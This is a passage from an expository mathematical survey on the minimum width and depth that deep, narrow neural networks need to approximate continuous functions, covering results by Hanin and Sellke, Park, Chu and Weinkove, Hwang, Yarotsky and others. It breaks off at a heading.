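It is not obvious that strings can approximate every continuous function, because each new maximum or minimum acts on the whole region and could spoil what earlier steps achieved. Hanin and Sellke first consider a finite set of points with prescribed values. They add the points in an order such that each new point s is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all the points so far. At a corner there is an affine function ℓ that is zero at s and as large as desired at every other point. If g is a string with the right values at the earlier points, and s should have the value v, the new string is

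max(min(g, v + ℓ), v − ℓ).

The two limits v + ℓ and v − ℓ are equal at s, so the value there becomes v. At the earlier points they are far enough apart to leave g unchanged. If s lay between earlier points, no affine function could be zero at s and positive at all of them.

For a continuous function on a ball, Hanin and Sellke add small regions instead of points. Let r be a radius with ω(r) ≤ ε. The string starts as the constant f(0), which is accurate to within ε on a ball of radius r around the centre. They then enlarge this region by adding thin tips (triangles in the plane, cones in higher dimensions) around its edge until it covers the whole domain.

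Let A be the point of a new tip, whose diameter is at most r, and let ℓ rise from 0 at A to ε at the far side of the tip. Clipping the string to the range from f(A) − ℓ to f(A) + ℓ keeps it within ε of f(A) throughout the tip. The target is also within ε of f(A) there, so the error is at most 2ε.

In the old region, the limits spread apart by at least ε for every distance r from A. The target changes by at most ε over each such distance, plus at most ε over any remainder shorter than r. So the target never lies more than ε outside the limits, and clipping cannot raise an error above 2ε. This bound holds however many tips the string adds, so starting with ε/2 gives the required accuracy. The pieces leave no gaps between them because each step extends a single continuous function that is already accurate on everything inside.

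With one output the width is n + 1, and Hanin and Sellke also prove that no smaller width is enough for ReLU. Mukherjee and Talukdar report the same minimum for leaky ReLU. With as many outputs as inputs, keeping the input takes about twice the width of packing, but with continuous activations packing is only guaranteed to approximate in L^p.

### Skip connections

The n input channels are necessary only because each layer receives just the previous layer's output. Ismailov studies networks in which every neuron also receives the original input directly. If the activation is continuous, these networks can approximate every continuous function on a compact set if and only if the activation is not affine. The activation need not be differentiable anywhere, since no neuron has to copy x. However, the theorem does not limit the width.

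Residual networks, or ResNets, have a different kind of skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. A residual block acts on a list z of numbers, the state, and replaces it with

z + V·σ(U·z + u),

where U·z + u is an affine map into the block's hidden neurons and V maps their outputs back to the state. Anything the block does not change passes through exactly, without using a neuron.

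If the state has n + m numbers, it can hold the input x and the running outputs. A block with one hidden neuron then computes one neuron of a wide network and adds its contribution to the outputs. This is the sideways construction without the copying errors.

Lin and Jegelka (2018) prove in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* that a residual network with a state of only n numbers and one ReLU neuron per block can approximate every integrable function with one output. The theorem bounds the integral of the error, although the abstract uses the word "uniformly".

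There is no room for a running sum beside the input, so the proof goes back to overwriting. With one input, the state is a single number R, and one block can replace it with max(R, αR + β) or min(R, αR + β) for any constants α and β. Suppose the target is constant on each of M intervals, with values h_1, …, h_M of absolute value at most H. The network first sets the intervals to different heights, one at a time, giving the k-th interval the height (k + 1)·H except at its thin sloping edges. For each interval, it flips a steep straight line upwards, folds it down again and cuts off the peak.

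Each interval now has its own height, which plays the same part as a location number in relocation. The network then works from the highest interval to the lowest and replaces R with

R + [(h_k − (k + 1)·H)/H]·ReLU(R − k·H).

For example, if two intervals have target values 3 and −1, then H = 3 and the heights are 6 and 9. The first correction uses ReLU(R − 6), which is 0 on the first interval and 3 on the second, and lowers R on the second from 9 to −1. The next correction uses ReLU(R − 3), which is now 3 on the first interval and 0 on the second, and lowers R on the first from 6 to 3. Once R reaches its final value on an interval, it is too low there for later corrections to change it.

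On the sloping edges, the function passes through other heights, so inputs there can get the wrong value, as in a transition band. Lin and Jegelka bound the integral of this error by 4MδH, where δ is the width of an edge. When the input has several coordinates, they build such functions for each coordinate, add them and cut off everything below a threshold. The result has a different height on each box of a grid.

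The network is more than one number wide, even though each block has only one neuron. Lin and Jegelka acknowledge that the skip connection could be counted as n more neurons, for a total of n + 1, the same as in a fully connected network. The saving is in the weights. With 1,000 inputs, a block has 2,001 adjustable constants, while a fully connected layer with 1,001 inputs and 1,001 outputs has about a million.

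Zhou, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks*, distinguish the *block width*, which is the length of the state, from the *inner width*, which is the number of hidden neurons in a block. They prove that, with inner width 1, the smallest block width for L^p approximation on compact sets is max(n, m). This holds for ReLU, leaky ReLU and a dozen similar activations, including GELU. No smaller block width works, however many hidden neurons each block has.

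For uniform approximation, Zhou and colleagues show that a block width of

min(n + m, max(2n + 1, m))

is enough, again with one neuron per block. With ten inputs and one output, the minimum is therefore 10 or 11. With ten of each it lies somewhere between 10 and 20. Once there are at least 2n + 1 outputs, the upper and lower bounds meet and the minimum is exactly m, so a network with ten inputs and thirty outputs needs a state of thirty numbers and no extra room for the input.

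## Why the necessary width depends on the input dimension

With one output, the construction that keeps the input has width n + 1. If the activation is continuous and monotone, meaning that it never decreases or never increases, networks of width n are not universal approximators, however deep they are. Their layers can stretch, bend and flatten n-dimensional space, but they have no extra dimension for lifting one part of it over another. With several outputs, related arguments give larger lower bounds, which in some cases match the widths of known constructions.

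### Fewer neurons than inputs or outputs

If a hidden layer has fewer than n neurons, the network loses information at that layer whatever the activation is. The simplest case is the first layer, where an affine map from n numbers to n − 1 numbers is constant along at least one direction. Kim and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with the target |x|² on the unit ball. The target is 0 at the centre and 1 where a line from the centre in that direction meets the sphere. The network has the same output at both points, so its error is at least 1/2 at one of them.

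The necessary width also depends on the output dimension m. If the last hidden layer has fewer than m neurons, every output lies in a hyperplane of m-dimensional space. With two outputs and one neuron, for example, the outputs all lie on a line, and no line passes close to all three corners of a triangle. Park and colleagues use a target function that equals each of the m + 1 corners of the m-dimensional counterpart of a triangle on a fixed share of the inputs. This makes the L^p error large as well as the uniform error.

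The minimum width is therefore at least max(n, m) for every activation and both kinds of error.

### Why width n is not enough

At width n, the affine maps need not discard anything, so the proof has to look at the shape of the functions that the network computes. Chu and Weinkove begin by changing the network very slightly so that no layer merges two points. Suppose that σ never decreases and that every hidden layer has n neurons. For a small t > 0, make two changes:

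- Replace σ(x) with σ(x) + t·x, which strictly increases.
- Add t times the identity matrix to the matrix of each affine map between hidden layers, and likewise to the first. The determinant of the new matrix is a polynomial in t of degree n, so it is zero for at most n values of t, and almost every small t makes the matrix invertible.

Chu and Weinkove also smooth the activation, which matters only for their later results. Each layer is now a continuous one-to-one map of n-dimensional space onto itself, and so is the composition G of all the layers. The output F is a weighted sum of G's n coordinates plus a constant. As t shrinks, the new network approaches the old one uniformly on every compact set. Any lower bound on the error of networks with one-to-one layers therefore holds for the original network too.

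A *level set* of F is the set of all points where F takes a particular value. Since F is a linear function of G, G maps each level set onto a hyperplane. (If the readout ignores G, F is constant and the level set is the whole space.) When n is at least 2, a hyperplane is in one piece and extends to infinity. The level set must also extend to infinity, because a continuous function cannot map a closed and bounded set onto an unbounded one.

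Now take the target

f(x) = (x_1 − 1/2)² + ⋯ + (x_n − 1/2)²

on the unit cube. It is 0 at the centre and 1/4 on the sphere of radius 1/2 around it. The level set of F through the centre runs off to infinity, so it crosses the sphere somewhere. F has the same value at the crossing as at the centre, while the values of f differ by 1/4, so the error is at least 1/8 at one of the two points.

On the ball inside this sphere, the constant 1/8 approximates the target with an error of exactly 1/8, so a width-n network does no better there than a constant, even with a million layers.

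With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, so this proof fails. The result is easier to prove in this case, though. A width-1 network with a monotone activation is monotone, so F(1/2) lies between F(0) and F(1). The target equals 1/4 at x = 0 and x = 1 and equals 0 at x = 1/2, so the error is again at least 1/8.

Hanin and Sellke first proved the bound for ReLU with a different argument. They consider the set S of inputs that activate every neuron. S is convex, and the network is affine on it. At any input outside S, some ReLU receives zero or a negative number and maps a whole ray to a point. Hanin and Sellke trace this ray back through the layers to show that the level set through the input is unbounded. This rules out every target function that has a closed, bounded level set surrounding a region where the function is not constant. Johnson's *Deep, skinny neural networks are not universal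 approximators* (2018) extended the bound to all uniformly continuous activations that can be uniformly approximated by one-to-one functions.

### How one extra dimension helps

With one input and two neurons, the network can bend the line at its midpoint. The layer

u = ReLU(x − 1/2) and v = ReLU(1/2 − x)

sends 0 to (0, 1/2), 1/2 to (0, 0) and 1 to (1/2, 0). The interval has become an L with its midpoint at the corner, and a straight line can now separate the midpoint from both ends. The sum u + v is 0 at the midpoint and 1/2 at each end, which a monotone function cannot match.

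With two inputs, a third neuron provides height. A max-min string of width 3 can keep x_1 and x_2 while it computes

y = min(x_1, 1 − x_1, x_2, 1 − x_2)

in three hidden layers. This turns the flat unit square into a pyramid, with height 1/2 at the centre and 0 along the edges. The plane at height 1/4 separates the top of the pyramid, which came from the middle of the square, from everything around it.

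This restricts a network used as a classifier that assigns an input x to class A if F(x) > c and to class B if F(x) < c. At width n, it cannot assign a point to A and every point of a sphere around it to B, because a level set of the perturbed network would connect the point to the sphere. The same holds with A and B swapped, so neither class can have a region surrounded by the other. At width n + 1, either class can have such a region.

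A narrow network can also fail to separate two classes when neither surrounds the other. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) considers two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, like neighbouring links of a chain. A width-3 network with a continuous monotone activation cannot move the rings to opposite sides of a plane.

Their proof tracks the *linking number*, which counts how many times one closed curve passes through another, with a sign for the direction. It is 1 or −1 for the interlocked rings and 0 for any two curves on opposite sides of a plane. An invertible affine map can change only its sign. An affine map that flattens space makes the images of two linked rings meet, so some point on one ring and some point on the other have the same output in every later layer.

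To deal with the activation, Ren and Lim slide each point x to its new position along the straight path

(1 − t)·x + t·σ(x), with t running from 0 to 1.

If σ never decreases and one coordinate of x is smaller than the same coordinate of another point y, it stays smaller until t reaches 1, so the two points cannot collide before then. The rings therefore never pass through each other, and the layer preserves their linking number. If σ never increases, the same argument applies after reflecting the coordinates.

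The proof works for two linked shapes in any number of dimensions n, provided that the shapes' own dimensions add up to n − 1. In the plane, the shapes are a point and a circle around it, as in the island example.

Folding is a way out that needs no extra width. Take a disc of radius 1 surrounded by a ring that starts at radius 2, both centred on the origin. Replacing each coordinate with its absolute value folds the plane twice and stacks all four quarters on top of one another. On the folded disc x_1 + x_2 is at most about 1.41, and on the folded ring it is at least 2, so a straight line separates them. ReLU alone cannot fold the plane like this at width 2, but a residual block can, because

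|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x).

Ren and Lim show that activations with a dip, such as GELU, can also fold, and that attention layers can fold approximately. Neural ordinary differential equations cannot fold, because they never map two different points to the same point.

### Curves that cross

With m > 1 outputs, the lower bound n + 1 and the upper bound n + m on the necessary width differ. The argument about level sets cannot close this gap, because a network of width n + 1 maps its input into a space with one more dimension, where a bounded region can be lifted away from its surroundings. The remaining obstructions come from targets that send different inputs to the same output, as does every function close enough to them.

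The smallest case has one input and two outputs, so the target is a curve in the plane. Kim and colleagues choose a curve that contains a cross. As x goes from 0 to 1/3, the target moves along the horizontal axis from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and as x goes from 2/3 to 1, it moves up the vertical axis from (0, −1) to (0, 1). Between 1/3 and 2/3, it can follow any continuous path from (−1, 0) to (0, −1).

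After the small perturbation, the output of a width-2 network with a monotone activation traces a curve that never intersects itself. But any curve that stays within 1/3 of the cross in each coordinate must intersect itself. To prove this, let P(a) be the network's output near (−a, 0) on the horizontal stroke and Q(b) its output near (0, b) on the vertical stroke, where a and b run from −1 to 1. Suppose that P(a) and Q(b) never coincide. Then scaling P(a) − Q(b) so that its larger coordinate in absolute value is 1 or −1 gives a continuous map from the square of pairs (a, b) to the square's boundary.

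By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map of a square into itself has a fixed point. Here that point must be on the edge, say with a = 1. But the first coordinate of P(1) is at most −2/3 and that of Q(b) is at least −1/3, so the first coordinate of P(1) − Q(b) is negative, and scaling cannot make it 1. The same argument rules out the other three sides. So the strokes meet, and width 2 is not enough. Yang and colleagues give another proof, using a version of the intermediate value theorem for several variables.

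Park and colleagues had already settled this case for ReLU with a different curve. One strand runs from (4, 3) to the origin, and a long arc runs from (−1, 0) round to (1, 0). The arc starts inside a box around the origin, exits on one side of the strand, and re-enters on the other. Together, the arc and the box surround the part of the strand outside the box.

ReLU pushes points to one side of a line, so after the last layer that moves anything inside the box, the whole curve lies on one side of some line through the box. The finished strand has to lie on both sides, so a later layer must move some part of the strand that is outside the box. But when a ReLU layer moves a surrounded point, it collapses a ray that runs from the point's new position through the old one to infinity. This ray crosses the arc or the box. If it crosses the arc, the layer merges two points that the target keeps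 apart. If it crosses the box, the layer moves something inside the box, which contradicts the assumption that no later layer does. Park and colleagues conclude that width 2 cannot bring the error down to 1/100, and that the minimum width is 3.

The crossing argument also works in higher dimensions. A surface and a curve that cross in three-dimensional space still meet after a small push, but a small push can separate two crossing curves. In general, a crossing in m-dimensional space survives small changes if the dimensions of the two pieces add up to m. An n-dimensional input space can contain one piece of dimension n and another of dimension m − n, as long as m − n is at most n. Kim and colleagues use this to prove that the width must be at least m + 1 for n < m ≤ 2n. Together with the bound n + 1, this gives the bound max(n, m) + 1 for m ≤ 2n that Rochau and colleagues state for continuous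 monotone activations.

### A map that winds twice

With two inputs and two outputs, these arguments show only that the width must be at least 3. Hwang (2023) proved in *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP* that the minimum for ReLU is 4, using a target function that wraps a circle twice around another circle. A closed loop of string lying flat on a can must cross itself if it winds around the can twice. If a width-3 network came close to the target, perturbing it would produce a closed curve that winds twice around such a can without crossing itself, which is impossible.

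Chu and Weinkove give an explicit version of the proof. They treat each point of the plane as a complex number z and take the target f(z) = z². This function doubles angles, so it wraps the unit circle twice around itself, and it sends z and −z to the same point. After a perturbation, a width-3 network becomes a one-to-one map from the plane into three-dimensional space. Its first two coordinates, g, approximate f, and its third coordinate, h, can be anything.

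Suppose first that g equals f exactly. On any circle around the origin, h has the same value at some pair of opposite points z and −z, as the single middle neuron of a continuous autoencoder does. All three coordinates then agree at z and −z, so the map is not one-to-one.

In fact g is only close to f, so g(z) and g(−z) may differ a little. The remedy is to shift both points by the same small amount w. Since

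f(z + w) − f(−z + w) = 4zw,

a suitable shift can cancel any small difference. It remains to find an angle for z and a shift w that make both g and h agree, which amounts to three equations in three unknowns.

Chu and Weinkove start from the system 4zw = 0 and cos θ = 0, where θ is the angle of z. Its only solutions have w = 0 and z pointing straight up or straight down. Swapping z and −z exchanges these two solutions, so they form one pair. Chu and Weinkove then deform this system continuously into the one they need to solve. As long as w does not reach the largest shift allowed, pairs of solutions can appear or disappear only two at a time, so the number of pairs stays odd and at least one remains.

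To get a concrete bound, let z have length 1/2 and allow shifts w of length up to 1/2, so that all the points stay in the unit disc. At the largest shift, 4zw has length 1. If the network's error is e, replacing f with g changes the difference by at most 2e, so no solution reaches the largest shift when e is below 1/2. Every width-3 network with a continuous monotone activation therefore has an error of at least 1/2 for z² somewhere on the unit disc. At width 4, ReLU networks can make the error as small as desired.

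### Immersions of projective space

To extend this proof to n inputs, Chu and Weinkove need a map that sends opposite points of a sphere to the same point and still allows small shifts to cancel small errors. Gluing each point of the sphere in n-dimensional space to its opposite gives *real projective space* of dimension n − 1. For n = 2, this space is a half circle with its ends joined, which forms another circle.

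An *immersion* is a smooth map that has no creases, sharp points or pinches. It is one-to-one near each point, although distant parts of the shape may pass through each other. A figure eight is an immersed circle, but a curve with a cusp is not. If projective space of dimension n − 1 has an immersion in n-dimensional space, then gluing opposite points of the sphere together and applying the immersion gives a map that sends opposite points to the same output. Chu and Weinkove extend this map to a shell around the sphere. Because the immersion flattens no direction, a small shift of the input can move the output in any direction.

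The number of equations now equals the number of unknowns for every such n. A point on the sphere contributes n − 1 unknowns and the shift contributes n, for a total of 2n − 1. With n outputs and width 2n − 1, the outputs give n equations and the spare coordinates give n − 1. The same deformation argument then produces two different inputs that the map sends to the same point, although it was assumed to be one-to-one. If there are only m < n outputs, Chu and Weinkove fill in the missing coordinates with those of the target itself, and the argument rules out width n + m − 1.

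They prove that the minimum width for continuous monotone activations is at least n + min(n, m) whenever such an immersion exists. By a classical result in topology, it exists only for n = 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. Hanin and Sellke's construction gives an upper bound of n + m, so for these n and any m ≤ n, the minimum width for ReLU networks is exactly n + m. The same is true of leaky ReLU. ReLU networks with eight inputs and eight outputs therefore need width 16 to approximate every continuous function uniformly, although width 8 is enough in L^p.

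For these input dimensions, no method can work with less width than the simple one of carrying the whole input alongside the output. Chu and Weinkove used ChatGPT to help discover this result and checked the arguments themselves. They do not expect the formula n + m to hold for every m ≤ n, but they have no counterexample.

### Many outputs, and the open cases

When there are many outputs, carrying the input uses more width than necessary. Hwang proves that leaky ReLU networks of width d, with slopes that may differ from layer to layer, can approximate every smooth, smoothly invertible map of d-dimensional space. This reduces the question to geometry, because the minimum width of these networks is then the smallest d for which every continuous target is close to the first m coordinates of an *embedding* of the cube in d-dimensional space. An embedding is an immersion in which no two parts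 of the shape meet.

Different inputs x always give different pairs (f(x), x), because the pair contains x. For smooth f, this map is an embedding in n + m dimensions, which gives the familiar upper bound of n + m on the width. If m is at least 2n + 1, a tiny adjustment to f removes every crossing without appending x, because two n-dimensional sheets have enough room to avoid each other in that many dimensions. This is part of Whitney's work on embeddings, and it shows that width max(2n + 1, m) is enough for leaky ReLU. Hwang's general bound is one neuron larger for ReLU and two larger for other continuous activations with a continuous, non-zero slope at some point.

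So with 10 inputs and 100 outputs, leaky ReLU needs exactly 100 neurons per layer instead of 110, and ReLU needs 100 or 101. When m = 2n, the crossing argument raises the lower bound to 2n + 1, which is the exact minimum for leaky ReLU. Yang and colleagues extend this result to the ELU and SELU activations, which replace the flat half of ReLU with an exponential curve.

For uniform approximation with ReLU, several ranges remain open:

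- If m is between 2 and n, and n is 5, 6 or at least 9, the minimum is between n + 1 and n + m. The smallest open case here is five inputs and two outputs, which need width 6 or 7.
- If m is between n + 1 and 2n, there is usually a gap even for the values of n that Chu and Weinkove cover. With two inputs and three outputs, the answer is 4 or 5.
- If m is greater than 2n, the minimum is m or m + 1.

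Hwang also points out a conflict in the literature over a 2023 claim by Li and others that a width of max(n + 1, m), plus one if m = n + 1, is enough for leaky ReLU. For two inputs and four outputs, this formula gives 4, but the crossing argument proves that at least 5 is needed. It also gives 3 for two inputs and two outputs, where the minimum is 4. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite the same work for one output, where its value of n + 1 agrees with the other results.

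### The known minimum widths

The table collects the main results. Unless it says otherwise, a width is the exact minimum for all n and m in that row.

| Activation | Error and domain | Inputs and outputs | Minimum width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Both, compact set | All | At least max(n, m) | Kim and colleagues |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, Softplus | L^p, compact set | All | max(n, m, 2) | Kim and colleagues |
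| Leaky ReLUs with slopes α and −α | L^p, compact set | All | max(n, m) | Rochau and colleagues |
| ReLU | L^p, whole space | All | max(n + 1, m) | Park and colleagues |
| ReLU | Uniform, compact set | m = 1 | n + 1 | Hanin and Sellke |
| ReLU | Uniform, compact set | n = 1, m = 2 | 3 | Park and colleagues |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Uniform, compact set | n = 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8; m ≤ n | n + m | Chu and Weinkove |
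| Continuous and monotone | Uniform, compact set | m ≤ 2n | At least max(n, m) + 1 | Rochau and colleagues |
| Leaky ReLU with adjustable slopes | Uniform, compact set | m ≥ 2n | max(2n + 1, m) | Hwang |
| ReLU and step | Uniform, compact set | All | max(n + 1, m) | Park and colleagues |
| ReLU and floor | Uniform, compact set | All | max(n, m, 2) | Cai, listed by Hwang |
| Squashable and floor | Uniform, compact set | All | At most max(n, m, 3) | Rochau and colleagues |

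Some of these results seem to contradict one another. Most of the differences come down to where a network can hide its mistakes.

A network of width 2 cannot uniformly approximate the target that is 0 at the centre of a disc and 1/4 on the circle around it. One of the network's level sets must run from the centre to the circle, so the network has the same value at both ends. The L^p error can still be small, because the level set can reach the circle through a narrow channel. If the channel is 0.001 wide and 0.5 long, its area is 0.0005. An error of 1/4 throughout the channel then adds 0.000125 to the integral of the absolute error, and a narrower channel adds less.

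A network can deal with a crossing similarly, by sending one strand on a quick detour round the end of the other that takes up only a tiny share of the inputs. On a line there is no room for a channel, because getting from the middle to the outside means passing through the points in between. This is why max(n, m, 2) includes the 2. With one input and one output, a monotone network of width 1 has large errors in L^p as well. Rochau and colleagues avoid the 2 by adding a leaky ReLU with a negative slope, whose graph is a V.

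On the whole space, the channel is unbounded. Park and colleagues show that if a width-n ReLU network has a non-zero value at a point where some neuron is inactive, it has the same value along an unbounded set. A ReLU network's slope is bounded, so its output remains at least half as large within some fixed distance of that set. This region has infinite volume, so the integral of the output's p-th power is infinite. The only width-n ReLU network with a finite integral is zero everywhere, and it cannot approximate any other target. On a cube, the channel ends at the boundary, and its volume can be as small as desired.

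**Activations with jumps.** A network with jumps can send nearby points far apart, so the arguments about crossings and double winding no longer apply. With two inputs and two outputs, networks that combine ReLU and step neurons need width 3, compared with 4 for ReLU alone. They still need width at least n + 1 in general. A step neuron gives the same output along a whole half-line, and a network of width n has no spare neuron to record the position on it. Park and colleagues prove that every level set of a width-n network with at least one step neuron is unbounded, so such a network still cannot approximate the target on the sphere.

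Floor neurons can do more than step neurons because the floor function is constant only on short intervals. One layer of n floor neurons can compute the whole-number part of K·x_j for every coordinate j, which sends each small box of the cube to its own grid point. The level sets of this layer are bounded boxes, so none of them has to reach the sphere. An affine map can then pack the grid point into a single number. A network of step neurons has to find each box through a series of tests, and it needs an extra neuron for the result of each test.

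**Non-monotone activations.** The bound of n + 1 can also fail for a continuous activation that is not monotone. With σ(t) = t², a single hidden layer of n neurons computes (x_1 − 1/2)² + ⋯ + (x_n − 1/2)² exactly, although no monotone network of width n can approximate it closely. Squaring gives t and −t the same value, so the first step of the proof, which turns the network into a one-to-one map, is impossible. This removes only the topological obstruction. The bound of max(n, m) remains, and width n may still not be enough for every target.

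## How many layers the constructions need

With ten inputs and one output, ReLU networks need only 11 neurons per layer to approximate every continuous function, but they may need an enormous number of layers. Suppose the target f never changes by more than the largest change in any coordinate, so that its slope is at most 1 in the maximum norm, and the permitted error is 0.1. The relocation network can then use cubes of side 0.2, which makes 5 per axis and 5^n in all. At 2n + 3 layers per cube, the totals are:

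| Inputs n | Cubes | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 175 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | about 225 million |
| 100 | about 8 × 10^69 | about 1.6 × 10^72 |

Halving the error doubles the number of cubes along each axis, so with ten inputs it multiplies the depth by 1,024. Mathematicians call this exponential growth with the number of inputs the *curse of dimensionality*.

Wide networks have the same problem. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a ReLU network with two hidden layers that also divides the cube into cells, and with cells of side δ it has on the order of (1/δ)^n neurons. When the width is fixed, the number of layers grows this way instead.

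The max-min strings of Hanin and Sellke can be even longer. If the domain has radius R and f changes by at most ε over a distance r, their bound on the number of layers grows like (R/r)^(n+1). The extra factor of R/r arises because the accurate region grows slowly. When that region is a ball of radius R, a tip of size r extends it outwards by only about r²/R, so reaching the edge of the domain takes about (R/r)² rounds. Each round needs about (R/r)^(n−1) tips to cover the surface.

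### How much of the depth is waste

The factor 2n + 3 is mostly unnecessary, because the relocation network tests the sides of every cube separately, although the cubes in a grid share their sides. Rounding one coordinate at a time, as the binary encoder does, takes only a few hundred layers for ten inputs, since there are only 50 intervals. Each cube then has its own code, and the network can look up the output in a table with about one layer per entry. This reduces the total from 225 million layers to about 10 million.

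Hernández and Zuazua get a similar reduction in layers with ReLU alone, although they measure the error in L^p. On the same grid, their network collapses all the boxes to points in about 100 layers. It then uses about 20 million layers, nearly all of its depth, to send the 9.8 million points to their output values.

They also bound the depth for non-negative functions in the Sobolev space W^(1,p), which contains the functions whose values and slopes both have a finite p-th power integral. At width n + 1, the number of layers is at most

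C·‖f‖^n·ε^(−n),

where the norm ‖f‖ combines the sizes of the function and its slopes, and C depends on n, p and the volume of the region. Hernández and Zuazua point out that some such condition is essential, because without one f could oscillate arbitrarily fast and no depth could be guaranteed in advance.

All these savings leave the factor 5^n in place.

### A lower bound from counting

We can test whether 5^n is avoidable by counting how many different functions the network must be able to approximate. The points whose coordinates are all 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 form a grid of 5^n points in the cube. At each point we put a pyramid of height 0.125 that falls to zero at distance 0.125 and points either up or down. The pyramids don't overlap and their slope is 1, so each of the 2^(5^n) choices of directions gives a different function in the class.

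A network with an error of at most 0.1 has a positive output at the tip of every upward pyramid and a negative output at the tip of every downward one. Different choices therefore need different networks. If an architecture has W weights with b bits each, it has at most 2^(bW) settings, so

b·W ≥ 5^n.

With ten inputs, the weights must hold at least 9.8 million bits, which takes about 305,000 weights at 32 bits each. With a hundred inputs, they must hold about 8 × 10^69 bits. The bound applies to every activation, width and depth because it depends only on the number of possible weight settings.

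If the weights can be any real numbers, they have infinitely many settings, so counting them proves nothing. For ReLU networks, we can instead use the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points at which a family of networks can produce every pattern of positive and negative outputs. The pyramids show that it must be at least 5^n here. A theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum bounds it above by a constant times W² for ReLU networks with W weights. So W must be at least a constant times 5^(n/2), the square root of the number of cubes. With ten inputs, 5^(n/2) is 3,125, far below the 9.8 million cubes.

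### Storing many digits in one weight

Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, proved that narrow networks can reach this square root. ReLU networks of width 2n + 10 with W weights can approximate every continuous function f on the unit cube with a uniform error of at most

a·ω(c·W^(−2/n)),

where ω is the modulus of continuity of f and the constants a and c depend only on n. No ReLU architecture can achieve an exponent better than 2/n for all continuous functions. Since the width is fixed, W is proportional to the depth. For a target with slope at most 1, the number of layers therefore grows like ε^(−n/2), compared with ε^(−n) for relocation.

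The construction first interpolates f on a coarse grid with about W cells, then records the remaining error on a finer grid with about W points in each cell, or W² points in all. It rounds this error to multiples of a unit large enough that the rounded errors at neighbouring points differ by at most one unit. The differences −1, 0 and 1 become the digits 0, 1 and 2 of a base-3 number, and the network stores all the digits for a cell in a single weight.

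The network extracts the digits one at a time, much as the decoder for packed outputs splits off blocks of binary digits. For example, from the base-3 number 0.201 it extracts 2, 0 and 1, which stand for differences of +1, −1 and 0. Each digit takes a fixed number of layers, so the number of layers needed for W digits is proportional to W.

The network needs to decode only the cells near the input, and all cells can share the same decoding layers, so about W layers are enough for W² points. Relocation, by contrast, needs separate layers for every cube.

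Yarotsky also proved that anything better than the exponent 1/n comes with two conditions:

- The weights cannot depend continuously on f. In the two-scale construction, a tiny change in f can alter a digit, which makes the stored weight jump. In the relocation network on a fixed grid, only the readout weights depend on f, and they change gradually with it.
- The network must be deep. For an exponent p between 1/n and 2/n, the depth must grow at least as fast as W^(pn−1)/ln W. At p = 2/n this is almost proportional to W.

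The saving also depends on the precision of the weights. A double-precision number holds only about 33 base-3 digits, while the construction needs weights with more digits as the network grows. If b is fixed, the bound b·W ≥ 5^n applies again, and the square-root saving is impossible.

The exponent describes how fast the depth grows as the error shrinks, but it doesn't give the depth at any particular error. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, prove a bound with explicit constants. In its narrowest form it guarantees an error of at most

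131·√n·ω(L^(−2/n))

with 11L layers plus a small constant. For ten inputs and slope at most 1, an error of 0.1 then requires about 10^19 layers, far more than the 225 million for relocation. The faster rate only wins once the error is below about 0.0007, where both bounds are near 10^30 layers. For ten inputs, this form has width 160 if the error is measured in L^p and about 16 million if it is uniform. The bound may be far from tight, but it shows that an optimal rate can be useless at ordinary accuracies.

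### Targets that need fewer layers

The pyramid functions are an extreme case because their value at one grid point gives no information about their value at the next, and many target functions are more regular.

**Convexity.** Hanin showed that k + 1 layers of width n + 1 approximate a convex function with slope at most S to within

C·S·n^(3/2)·k^(−2/n).

The exponent is the same as Yarotsky's, but this network needs no hidden digits, because each layer only takes the maximum of the current output and one more affine function. Approximating x² on [0, 1] shows why this is efficient. The tangent at a point t differs from x² by (x − t)², so the 50 tangents at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99 give an error of at most 0.0001. A staircase needs 5,000 steps for the same error.

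If f is smooth, with bounded derivatives up to order s, a polynomial can approximate it well across a much larger cell than a constant can. On a cell of side h, the polynomial's error is of order h^s, and h^s is about 0.001 when h = 0.25 and s = 5. Shen and colleagues report that ReLU networks with L layers and width proportional to n achieve an error of order (L/ln L)^(−2s/n). With n = 10 inputs and s = 5, halving the error only about doubles the depth.

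The table compares these growth rates for one output. Unless it says otherwise, the targets have slope at most 1.

| Construction | Width | Layers grow like | Factor when the error halves, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min strings (Hanin and Sellke) | n + 1 | ε^(−(n+1)) | 2,048 |
| Relocation | n + 2 | ε^(−n) | 1,024 |
| Two scales (Yarotsky) | 2n + 10 | ε^(−n/2) | 32 |
| Convex targets (Hanin) | n + 1 | ε^(−n/2) | 32 |
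| Smooth targets, s = 5 (Shen and colleagues) | Proportional to n | ε^(−n/10), up to logarithms | About 2 |

Suppose f is the average of 50 functions, each with slope at most 1 and each depending on a different pair of the 100 inputs. It is enough to approximate each function to within 0.1, which takes 25 squares and 175 layers per function. A network that keeps its input can compute the functions one after another in about 8,750 layers of width 105. Without using this structure, it would need about 10^72 layers.

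*New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) treats a much more general case, in which f is built by composing smooth functions that each take at most d inputs. The exponent in its rate for estimating f from data depends on d instead of n. This is not a fixed-width theorem, since the networks get wider as the accuracy increases, but the exponent depends on d because of how f is built, not because of the networks' width.

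The network only has to cover the places where inputs occur, so it needs fewer layers when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. If all inputs lie on a curve of length 10 in the 100-dimensional cube, with length measured in the maximum norm, 50 small cubes centred on the curve are enough. Relocation then takes about 10,000 layers. Tang obtains a similar reduction for smooth surfaces of higher dimension. Outside the small cubes, the approximation theorem guarantees nothing about the output.

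### Fitting N points with two neurons per layer

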